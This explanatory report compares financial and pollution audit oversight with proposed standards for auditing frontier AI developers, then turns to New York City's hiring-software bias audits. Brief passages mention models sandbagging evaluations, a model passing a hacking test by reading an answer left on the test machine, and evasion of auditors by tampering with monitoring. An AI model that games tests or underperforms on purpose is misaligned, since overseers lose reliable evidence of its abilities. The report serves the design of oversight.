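Fees at the larger audit firms also rose after harsh inspection reports, which suggests that the auditors were doing more work, since merely becoming more pessimistic would not have given them extra costs to pass on. DeFond and Lennox found that firms that issued more adverse opinions did not get better results at their next inspection, so a firm had little to gain from issuing them just to please the inspectors.

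After three years of pressure from inspectors, Big Four auditors were still giving clean opinions to about nine in ten of the clients whose accounts later proved materially wrong. The share of these clients that received an adverse opinion rose from 3.8% in 2010 to 9.0% in 2013. In the version published in 2017, DeFond and Lennox added that earlier research had generally found little evidence that inspections improve American audits.

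### Whether investors noticed

Inspection can also give people more reason to trust the accounts. In *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2015, revised 2019), Gipper, Leuz and Maffett measured how much a company's share price moves when its profits differ from what analysts forecast. If investors doubt the reported figures, the price should move less.

The PCAOB inspected auditors at different times, and companies' financial years end on different dates, so the new regime did not reach every company at once. For the large audit firms, Gipper and colleagues compared 4,289 companies with American auditors to 579 foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors were not yet open to inspection. They measured the change in share price over the three days around each announcement of annual profits.

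Before the inspections, when a company's profits per share differed from the forecast by 1% of the share price, the price moved by about 3.7%. Afterwards it moved by about 4.4%, almost a fifth more. For a $50 share, profits of 50 cents per share above the forecast would have raised the price by about $1.85 before the inspections and $2.20 after them.

The main difficulty is that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed many things at about the same time. Investors might have responded to its other rules, or to companies' own efforts to look honest after Enron. But the effect was even stronger among companies that were exempt from the Act's new audits of internal controls, and it was not concentrated among Arthur Andersen's former clients, which had the most reason to try to look honest. The PCAOB also phased in its inspections of small audit firms over three years, so the researchers could compare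 American companies with one another. They found an increase there too.

However, the share price reflects what investors believe about an audit. They might have trusted the accounts more just because a regulator existed, whether or not auditors did better work. Gipper and Leuz had both held research or advisory posts at the PCAOB, though it did not fund the study. The paper does not compare the benefits of inspection with its costs.

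*Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff, 2019) examined whether the extra trust financially benefited companies outside the United States. After their auditor received an inspection report with no deficiencies, companies raised additional outside capital worth 1.4% of their assets and increased their investment by 0.5% of assets. For a company with $200 million of assets, that would be $2.8 million of capital and $1 million of investment. The effects were larger in countries where no local regulator inspected auditors. The estimate of capital raised is not very stable, since a summary by the business school MIT Sloan put it at 0.5% of assets.

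An earlier draft, *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility* (Shroff 2015), distinguishes improvements in companies' accounts from increases in trust in those accounts. It studied companies that were not under American regulation but shared an auditor with a company that was. The PCAOB published its inspection reports an average of 863 days after finishing the inspections. The companies' accounts appeared to improve soon after the inspection, but their borrowing and investment rose only after the report became public, apparently because lenders and investors could not see the improvement before then.

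### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required yearly audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different way of running the audits (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent a report to the regulator. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reporting, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, the regulator barely reviewed the reports because it thought they were inaccurate.

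Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, or $480, for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system for the audit years 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
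|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee | Whatever the two sides agree, on average about 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit |
| Checks on the auditor's readings | Very few | Independent engineers repeat a random 20% of them without warning |
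| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter |

Engineers from independent colleges did these back-checks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. Towards the end of the experiment, they also visited some plants under the old system, whose auditors had no warning that this might happen. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the engineers' measurements.

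Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors also reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, at 75–100% of it, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. The auditors had apparently made up figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

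The new system cut these false clearances by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the same firm could be honest or dishonest depending on the terms of its work. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still put 39% of plants just below the dust limit, while back-checks found 14% there.

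More truthful reports led to cleaner plants. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For organic waste in water, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Many of these plants had been so far above the limit that they remained above it, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose.

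The size of the drop in pollution is less certain than that of the drop in false reports. A few plants under the old system had extremely high pollution readings, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme ones, their estimate of the drop in pollution shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The experiment also can't show which part of the new system did the most good, because every plant in it got random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and back-checks together. There is some separate evidence on the accuracy bonus, which started a year later. Auditors' reported readings then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to those at the other plants, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest. But this was a comparison over time, and the bonus wasn't randomly assigned, so something else that changed at the start of the year could have caused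 the rise.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. If a central fund had paid the auditors but plants had still chosen them, auditors known to be lenient would have gotten more work. If the researchers had assigned auditors at random but nobody had repeated the measurements, an auditor could have stayed at home and collected the fee, or taken a bribe from the plant.

### Inspections that auditors can see coming

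The back-checks in Gujarat worked partly because auditors could not tell which readings the engineers would repeat. KPMG avoided this uncertainty in its PCAOB inspections. After doing badly in earlier ones, it hired people from the PCAOB who brought confidential information with them. Its staff later obtained lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, then reviewed those audits and improved the files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019, the SEC fined KPMG $50 million for this and for cheating by its auditors on internal training exams.

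Inspecting some of a firm's audits is supposed to indicate the quality of the rest. If the firm knows in advance which files the inspectors will open, it can fix only those. Its inspection results then improve without any benefit to its other clients.

Even without a leak, a firm may be able to predict which of its audits will be inspected, because inspectors favour risky audits and a firm can often work out which of its own look risky. *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process* draws on transcripts from the trial of David Middendorf, a former KPMG partner, and on records of PCAOB searches through companies' public filings. Its model uses only public data, and the model's predictions closely matched the Big Four audits that inspectors chose.

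Auditors seem to put in less effort when they don't expect a review. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* examines the reviews that audit firms carry out on their own teams. Teams could often predict these reviews and worked harder on the audits that the firm later selected. They returned to their earlier level of effort after a good rating, but worked harder on the same client's later audits after a bad one. The PCAOB's inspections are a separate programme with heavier penalties, but auditors face much the same temptation to work less on audits they don't expect to be inspected.

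Auditors share the Cato author's complaint about paperwork and say that inspectors also punish mere disagreements over professional judgement. The PCAOB inspected 4,668 audits between 2009 and 2022, according to Center for Audit Quality figures published by NACD, an association of company directors. Inspectors found about 31% deficient, but fewer than 1% led to a "Big R" restatement, in which a company reissues past accounts because of a serious error. The Center concludes that inspections confirm auditors' opinions 99% of the time.

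Inspectors usually examine only the riskier parts of an audit and do not redo the company's accounts, so they can miss errors. In the inspections that DeFond and Lennox studied, the inspectors never concluded that an auditor should have issued an adverse opinion instead of a clean one. They criticised missing or inadequate tests, but nobody knows how many of those tests would have uncovered a real weakness if done properly.

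The PCAOB replies that it reports a fault only if the auditor failed to get enough evidence, and that its inspectors consider other persuasive proof when the paperwork is missing. If inspection had only produced more paperwork, it would also be hard to explain why investors responded more strongly to reported profits.

### What applies to AI auditors

Much of the accounting evidence depends on large samples. DeFond and Lennox needed thousands of opinions to detect a rise from 2.0% to 5.2%, but the White House accord covers only six companies. If a fifth of all AI audits were seriously flawed, an oversight body that examined five of them would have about a 33% chance (0.8^5) of finding nothing wrong. Its published deficiency rate would be almost no help in judging whether auditing was getting better or worse.

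With so few AI audits, however, an oversight body could examine all of them, so auditors couldn't gain an advantage by predicting or finding out which ones would be inspected. The body could also look closely at each audit's evidence, whereas the PCAOB has to infer a large firm's quality from a small share of its work. But each inspection would improve fewer other audits, because a Big Four firm can apply a criticism to its work for hundreds of other clients, while an AI auditor may have only one or two.

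Random assignment would also be harder for AI audits. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. If only three firms could audit a frontier developer and two of them had advised it on its safety controls, one firm without a conflict of interest would remain, so the auditor could not be chosen at random.

The conflict of interest, however, exists even in a small market. An auditor who wants a client's next contract has a reason to please it whether there are 473 possible clients or six, and losing one client out of six hurts more. The PCAOB studies cannot show how much would change if someone else paid, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act left companies paying their own auditors. The Gujarat experiment changed who paid, but it also changed who chose the auditor and how often someone checked the work, so it gives little support to a plan that only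 sends the auditor's fee through a central fund.

Back-checks would also need some adaptation for AI. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply in other sectors. Two engineers who measure dust in the same chimney should get similar results, but two auditors testing an AI model might not, because the developer may update the model between tests and small changes in how an evaluator asks the questions can change the answers. For re-performance, in which a second auditor repeats an audit, the company would have to keep the same version of the model and give both auditors the same access. Otherwise the auditors could disagree without either being wrong.

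Gujarat's regulator could also act on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants at least once, so plant owners had good reason to fear a truthful report. The White House accord gives nobody outside the company that kind of power.

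## What would an AI auditing standard have to say?

An AI auditing standard would have to cover what the auditor examines, what access the company must give, how much evidence is enough, which ties to the company disqualify an auditor, what goes into the report, when its conclusion expires, and what the auditor concludes if the company refuses access. No accepted standard for frontier AI covers all of this. The fullest proposal is the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, which also sorts audits into four levels by how much readers can rely on them. Some of its many co-authors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, and would probably benefit if companies bought more audits, though the paper openly describes how much a cheap audit can miss.

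### One model or the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can give a misleading picture of the rest. A developer usually has many models in use, including research versions for its own staff and custom versions for particular customers. Some of these may have weaker safeguards than the public product, so an auditor who examines only that product may miss the most dangerous model.

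Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but carry it out when other software splits it into small steps. A company may protect its public service well but carelessly store the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

The paper therefore asks auditors to look at a company's models and systems, its governance and its computing hardware. Hardware matters to a safety audit because training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing. If a company's records don't show what its chips were doing, it may have trained a model it hasn't disclosed, or it may just keep poor records.

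The risks in scope are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The list left out only incidents that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm. This is only a modest test, because the database cannot include disasters that have not happened yet.

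Auditing a whole company costs more, and the auditor has to summarize many controls in a few conclusions. A narrow audit can still be useful if the report makes its limits clear. The standard could let a company buy an audit of one model but forbid it to advertise the result as an assessment of the whole company. It should also let the auditor widen the scope during the audit, because some problems only become apparent then.

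### What the auditor gets to see

The minimum is black-box access, in which the auditor sends the model requests and reads its answers as a customer would, but with a much higher limit on requests. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's weights and internal calculations. Grey-box access is between the two.

Auditors also need a version of the model without its safeguards. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, it may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but be blocked by a filter. An auditor can tell which by switching the filter off. The difference affects how much a customer should worry about people getting around the filter.

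Deeper access helps auditors avoid both underestimating and overestimating a model's abilities. An auditor may discover that a model is more capable than its public version appears. The auditor may also learn from the logs that a model passed a hacking test by finding the answer in a file someone had left on the test computer. Without the logs, the auditor would have reported a skill that the model might not have.

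Companies reasonably worry about leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work at the company's offices or on monitored computers, and that only some members of the team see the most sensitive material. Companies use similar arrangements when they inspect each other's secrets before a merger. The test environment should also stop the company from watching the tests, since it could otherwise train its next model on the questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both sides' secrets, but when the paper was written they had used it only on small models that were not in commercial use.

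### How much evidence is enough

To gather sufficient evidence, an auditor has to decide how many attempts the model gets at each test question, as well as how many questions to include. Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of system in 10% of attempts. With one attempt per system, it will score about 10% and look unreliable. An attacker who can try 20 times has about an 88% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.9^20), if the attempts are independent. They usually won't be, because a model that misunderstands a system once will tend to misunderstand it again, so the true chance is probably lower. Still, two careful auditors could report very different risks for the same model unless the standard makes them state how many attempts they allowed and why.

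A model may also score too high if it has seen the questions during training, and it will score too low if it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep the auditor's questions or train on them. They also suggest planting distinctive strings of text in the test material. If a later model can reproduce the strings, it was probably trained on that material.

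They recommend that auditors register their questions, measurements and pass marks before seeing any results. A company then can't talk the auditor into a lower pass mark after a bad score, and an auditor who wants an alarming headline can't run 40 tests and report only the worst result. Auditors should still be free to investigate something unexpected, but they should say which results weren't part of the original plan.

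In July 2026, an international network of government AI institutes issued advice on automated evaluations of large language models, in which a second model often marks the answers. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) presents the advice as help for third-party evaluators, among others. An auditing standard could refer to guidance like this for test scores, but it would need its own rules for interviews, company records and other audit evidence.

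### What the report says and when it expires

Brundage and colleagues say an audit report should include the scope and anything left out of it, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and recommendations. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* adds that evaluators should state which risk they tested for and what kind of user they had in mind. A test that imitates ordinary customers, for example, shows little about what a skilled criminal could do with the model.

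Some details would be dangerous to publish. The UK AI Security Institute, summarising the Canadian advice, mentions data on chemical and biological hazards and methods for getting around a model's safeguards. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would therefore receive the full report, while the public would see a summary. The auditor should confirm that the summary is fair, because the company could otherwise publish only the most favourable findings.

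The company should be able to correct factual mistakes before the report is final. This protects it from false findings but also lets it press for softer wording. The proposed safeguard is to record the company's objections and how the auditor dealt with them, so that an oversight body could later see what changed and why.

A financial audit covers a year that has already ended, but an AI company may change its model the week after an audit. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a system that passed last month may behave differently today. An audit report should therefore name the model version, its safety settings and the tools it could use, such as a web browser. If the company makes a significant change to any of these, the report's conclusion should stop applying until the auditor has checked the system again.

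The timing of later checks would depend on what the auditor is checking. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing governance once or twice a year, reviewing models after a new release or a serious incident, and using software to monitor day-to-day changes. They admit there is no agreement on how large a change must be to require a new audit. An auditor who had to review every small update would never finish, but a company that could decide which changes count could keep an old certificate for a very different product. A fixed end date, perhaps six months after the audit, would at least limit how long a bad rule could keep an outdated certificate valid.

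### When the company refuses access

Brundage and colleagues think that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, assuming that the missing evidence would have counted against the company. They cite international and American auditing rules as precedents, including the PCAOB's AS 3105. But AS 3105 is milder, ordinarily calling for a disclaimer rather than a conclusion that the accounts are wrong.

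The milder rule seems better for AI as well. A company that won't hand over a model without its safeguards might be hiding a dangerous skill, but it might also fear a leak or be embarrassed about something unrelated to safety. An auditor who reports a danger from the refusal alone risks a false finding. The auditor could instead report what the company refused and the reason it gave, and withhold any conclusion that depends on the missing evidence. The refusal would still count against the company, provided that the public summary has to mention it.

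### The four AI Assurance Levels

Accountants distinguish between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues instead propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each costing more and requiring more access than the one below it. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with the option to turn some safeguards off; some internal documents; the company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps in policies; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practices that differ from the documents; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment |
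| AAL-2, moderate | Several months at least; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use; interviews with staff in several departments | Sloppy safety work; selective reporting of good test results; practices that differ from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training of models; sophisticated fraud |
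| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; any system, decision or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training projects; serious misstatements | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring system or the hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, checks on the chips themselves, unannounced inspections and several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training projects | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in the cryptography |

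Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In the summary they call both AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible at present, but later they call only AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 at least "very difficult". They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, given enough investment. They compare AAL-4 to the checks countries carry out under arms control treaties, and think it might one day be needed for an agreement between the United States and China.

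Customers could easily mistake the levels for safety grades. A level describes how confident the auditor is, so the auditor in an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. The levels deal mostly with what a company might hide, and much less with mistakes the auditor might make.

### One claim at four levels

Suppose a company claims that a model it is about to release "cannot reliably help with novel cyberattacks". The auditor can't test this claim until someone defines "novel" and "reliably". The company and the auditor agree that an attack is novel if it uses an unpublished software flaw. They also agree that the model helps reliably if, with its safeguards off, it can exploit such flaws in at least 10% of 200 test programs, given 20 attempts at each.

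**AAL-1.** The auditor tests the model for three weeks through the company's interface, and the model exploits 4 of the 200 programs, or 2%. The auditor may conclude that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that this version can reliably help with novel attacks. This conclusion is weaker than the company's claim because the auditor might have used poor tools or clumsy instructions, and is trusting the company to have provided the right model.

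**AAL-2.** Over several months, security specialists build better tools for the model, and its score rises to 8 programs, or 4%. They look for signs of sandbagging and confirm that the model they tested is the one customers will use. They also repeat some of the company's tests and find that the company left its worst result out of its safety report. The auditor may now conclude that the released model stayed well below the limit under extensive testing, and that the company reported its results selectively. This still assumes that the company has disclosed all its relevant models.

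**AAL-3.** The auditor can see every model and check the records of computing use, and so finds an internal version that had extra training in computer security and exploits 60 of the programs (30%). The claim is still true of the released model, but the auditor can no longer let the company imply that it has no model with this ability. The report would have to cover who can use the internal version and how well the company protects it from theft. Continuous monitoring would alert the auditor if the company later put the stronger model into the public product.

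At **AAL-4**, several teams check the chips and records independently and visit the data centres without warning. They may conclude that the released model is below the limit and that the disclosed model is the only one above it, even if the company was actively trying to deceive them.

Even at AAL-4, saying that a model "cannot" exceed the limit would be too strong. The higher levels remove most doubts about the company's honesty, but an attacker might find a better way to use the model a month after the audit. The auditor can say only that the model stayed below the limit with the best methods available at the time.

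An auditor with more access can also clear a company. Suppose the AAL-1 auditor had found that the model exploited 22 of the 200 programs, or 11%, and reported that the claim was false. An AAL-2 auditor who could search some of the training data might discover that 12 of those 22 flaws had appeared on an obscure website before the model was trained, so they weren't novel. Excluding those 12 programs, the model exploited 10 of 188, about 5%, and the AAL-1 auditor's finding was wrong.

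### Rules on independence

The independence rules that Brundage and colleagues discuss come mostly from financial auditing and similar fields:

- **Shares.** The lead auditor may not directly own shares in the company. Other members of the team must disclose any they own.
- **Revenue.** An audit firm should not depend heavily on one client. Other fields typically set the limit at 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees.
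- **Cooling-off periods.** People must wait before moving from an AI company to an auditor of that company, or in the other direction. The paper does not suggest how long. In American financial auditing, the wait is a year for an auditor who wants to become a client's finance chief.
- **Advice.** A firm must keep auditing strictly separate from consulting, so it could not audit a safeguard that it had helped to design.

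The auditor's fee also must not depend on the result. This rule is easy to follow but weak, because the auditor may still want to be hired again. At AAL-3 and above, the paper calls for funding from someone other than the company.

These rules are hard to apply because few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and many of those people have worked for the companies that make them. Former employees often still own shares, which they may not be able to sell quickly if the company is private. A long cooling-off period would exclude the people who know best where problems might be, and by the time it ended, some of what they knew would be out of date.

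The revenue limit is even harder to meet. Suppose a specialist firm audits all six companies that signed the White House accord, charges them the same fee and has no other clients. Each company would provide 16.7% of the firm's revenue, which is over both limits. To do a single $1 million audit within the limits, the firm would need total fees of at least $6.7 million a year under the 15% rule, or $10 million under the 10% rule. The big accounting firms could easily meet either limit, but they sell a lot of consulting, so they are more likely to break the rule on advice. A strict revenue limit could therefore push the work towards firms with a different conflict of interest.

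Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical jobs as subcontractors, while an independent lead auditor takes responsibility for the conclusions. They recognise that the lead auditor might be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work, and think that making lead auditors sign their reports might help. They also want to train academics as auditors, although a researcher who hopes to work for an AI company is not entirely independent of it either.

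If some rules have to be relaxed while the pool is small, the revenue limit is probably the best choice, because a firm can publish how much it earns from each client and readers can take that into account. There is much less reason to relax the ban on firms auditing their own advice, since a firm can comply by turning down either the advisory work or the audit.

### What exists already

Several existing documents contain parts of a standard. Some set criteria for companies, and others set rules for the people who examine them:

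| Document | What it requires of the company | What it requires of the auditor or evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Nothing about how safe its models must be | Independence, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and openness about scope and limits on access |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A system for managing its AI, including policies and risk assessments | Nothing |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Nothing | Competence and impartiality in certifying companies under ISO/IEC 42001 |
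| SOC 2 criteria | Controls over security and, optionally, over matters such as privacy | Nothing |
| AICPA attestation standards | No specific controls | Rules for gathering evidence and reporting an opinion |
| AIUC-1 | Safeguards for AI agents | Technical tests every quarter and an audit |

AEF-1 comes closest to an auditing standard for frontier AI. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends it as a basis for contracts between developers and outside evaluators. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, evaluators must be free to choose their own methods, and their pay must not depend on the results. They must also disclose who they are, what they examined and any restrictions on what they may publish. These disclosures would make a weak evaluation easier to recognise. But AEF-1 covers evaluations, and an evaluator could comply with it fully without forming a view on whether the company is safe.

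ISO/IEC has separate standards for companies and for the bodies that certify them, much as accounting does for companies and their auditors. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to companies, and 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) applies to certifiers, adding AI-specific requirements to an older standard for certifiers in general. The weakness is that a certificate under 42001 covers a company's management system. A company can have a well-run system for assessing risks and still decide to release a dangerous model, so the certificate wouldn't settle the claim about cyberattacks.

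The AICPA and AIUC offering combines criteria, tests and an auditor. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The SOC 2 half is more established. Nexurion's *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2*, a guide from a company in that market, explains that a Type 1 report covers whether controls were well designed at one point in time, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over three to twelve months. A licensed accountant signs the report and can give an unfavourable opinion or none.

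The AIUC-1 half tests the AI agent itself. KPMG, for example, had one of its agents certified after more than 900 technical tests, including attempts to trick it with hidden instructions. These tests are useful to a business that wants to buy an agent, but they would show much less about the developer of the underlying model, such as whether it had trained a more dangerous model or could protect its weights.

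The AIUC-1 process also has a possible conflict of interest. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, AIUC's team helps the client fix gaps in its safeguards and then runs the technical tests, so AIUC is testing safeguards it helped to improve. A separate firm does the final audit. Schellman, one of these firms, says it only assesses clients and doesn't advise them, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit of the client's policies and operational controls. The outside audit reduces the problem, but if the auditor accepts AIUC's results without repeating any of the tests, much of the evidence still comes from a company that advised the client.

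### The missing criteria

Even perfect rules for auditors would leave them with little to measure AI companies against. The Control Institute's *Assurance Engagement*, a reference page on security compliance, lists "suitable criteria" among the five things an assurance engagement needs. A financial auditor who finds misstated revenue can point to the FASB rule the company broke, but an auditor who finds that a model can exploit 4% of test programs has no rule for deciding whether that is acceptable.

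Brundage and colleagues say there are no universally accepted criteria for frontier AI detailed enough to audit against. Laws mostly require companies to have a safety policy and leave much of its content to them. Coverage also varies by risk. Company policies, California's and New York's frontier AI laws, and the European Union's code of practice for AI models all cover information security fully. The company policies and the European code only partly cover social harms such as emotional dependence, and the two state laws don't cover them at all.

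Accounting rules are easier to agree on than AI auditing standards because they concern money, and people can usually check later how much arrived. The danger from an AI model depends on who uses it and how well potential victims can defend themselves, and the worst outcomes may never have happened before. Setting a limit also means judging how much danger is acceptable in return for a useful product, and technical skill doesn't give an auditor any special authority to decide that.

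Auditors can still check whether a company's own claims are true, but this can reward companies for making vague claims. Suppose two companies release models that can each exploit 12% of the test programs. The first promised that its model would stay below 10%, so it fails its audit. The second promised only that its model would give attackers "no significant help", and its auditor lets it pass. The first company now has a reason to make a vaguer promise next time. An auditing standard could discourage this by forbidding auditors to give an opinion on claims that are too vague to test. It could also require them to publish the measured result next to the verdict. If both auditors used the same test, readers could then see that both models scored 12%.

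Another idea, which Brundage and colleagues mention without endorsing, is that governments could set a maximum level of risk and private bodies could work out how to stay below it. Elected officials would then decide how much danger is acceptable. But someone would still have to turn a limit on, say, the yearly chance of a major cyberattack into a score on a test, and experts disagree about how to do that.

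### Fixed rules or general principles

An auditing standard could consist of fixed rules, such as "give the model 20 attempts at each task", or general principles, such as "gather sufficient evidence". Fixed rules make audits easier to compare and violations easier to prove. They also help an honest auditor resist pressure from a client, who can't argue with a number in the standard. Under a general principle, an auditor who wants to keep a client can claim that 50 requests were sufficient, and a company can look for the auditor with the most relaxed interpretation.

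The case for principles is that AI changes faster than standards do. The AICPA is updating its SOC 2 criteria (Umesh 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*), with comments due by 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). Rules for auditors can take much longer. Comments on the AICPA's proposed revision of its attestation standards were due by June 2026, but the new version would not take effect until June 2029 (RSM, *AICPA exposes drafts on sustainability and other attestation standards*). A hacking test written into a standard on that timetable would probably be far too easy by the time auditors had to use it.

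When NIST, the US standards agency, outlined a proposed standard on AI testing, it chose to set out principles rather than prescribe particular methods because the methods were changing so quickly. Fixed tests are also easier to manipulate. A developer that knows exactly which 200 programs the auditor will use can train its model to fail on those programs without making it any safer.

Brundage and colleagues favour lasting goals with practices that can change, and point to the PCAOB's AS 1000 as a model for the goals. AS 1000 leaves the auditor to judge what evidence is persuasive, but another PCAOB standard, AS 1215 on documentation, requires audit firms to complete their files within 14 days. An AI standard could also include specific rules where they would still make sense for a much more capable model. Examples are a ban on owning shares in the client, a duty to report every refusal of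 access, and a duty to keep the tested version of the model so that someone else can repeat the audit. A rule setting the number of attempts at a hacking task might become outdated as models improve. The standard could instead require auditors to follow separate guidance that experts update every few months, and to explain any departure from it in the report.

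## What has happened where AI audits are already done?

New York City has required yearly audits of hiring software since July 2023. Few employers published an audit, many of the published ones could not show whether the software was biased, and the city agency in charge missed most of the likely problems in them. Outside assessments of frontier models have produced more specific findings. In the most recent case, Anthropic gave the evaluators a great deal of internal data and then decided how much of it the public could see.

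New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or sorts applicants for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the software. The law is the fullest test so far of compulsory AI audits, because researchers have had time to collect the audits, interview the auditors and examine the regulator's work.

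### What the auditor calculates

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 80 of the men and 30 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, which gives an impact ratio of 1 for men and 0.75 for women. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women. If the software gives candidates a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median.

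Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group. The women's ratio of 0.75 is below that threshold. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the auditor has no criterion for passing or failing the software. Local Law 144 itself allows the employer to publish the 0.75 and keep using the software.

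In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning group, but the team published its data and code so others can check the results. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The low ratios were always for racial groups or combinations of race and sex, never for men or women as a whole.

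Some of those low ratios may be due to chance, because an audit covers many groups and some are tiny. If the software advances half of all applicants regardless of race, a group of ten still has about a 17% chance of getting three or fewer people through, which gives a ratio of 0.6 or less. The law lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some false alarms, but it often means nobody learns how the software treats Native American or Pacific Islander applicants.

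The median rule can hide bias in much larger groups. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argued before the law took effect that the rule could not reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are spread above and below the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. An auditor could follow the law fully and report an impact ratio of 1, which indicates equal rates. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and they are 18 men and 2 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.11.

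Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, which went on to produce about a fifth of the audit reports in the later collection. The firm had a commercial interest in the law, but its staff still said publicly that the required measure was flawed.

### Who may audit, and with whose data

The city's rules on independence are fairly strict. The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the software, and must not have a job with the employer or the vendor, or a significant financial stake in either. But an auditor needs no particular qualifications, and no organisation registers or licenses auditors.

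The rules also leave most of the method to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules don't settle whether an audit covers only the software or the whole hiring process around it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes audits under the law that go beyond the minimum by also examining how the company manages the software and whether it has assessed the risks. An auditor who checks only the ratios can still call the result a bias audit.

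Auditors normally use records of real candidates, but the law allows "test data" if there are too few records for a meaningful result, and doesn't require that data to resemble real applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used scores from a random number generator. Random scores can't favour any group except by luck, so such an audit would clear almost any hiring software.

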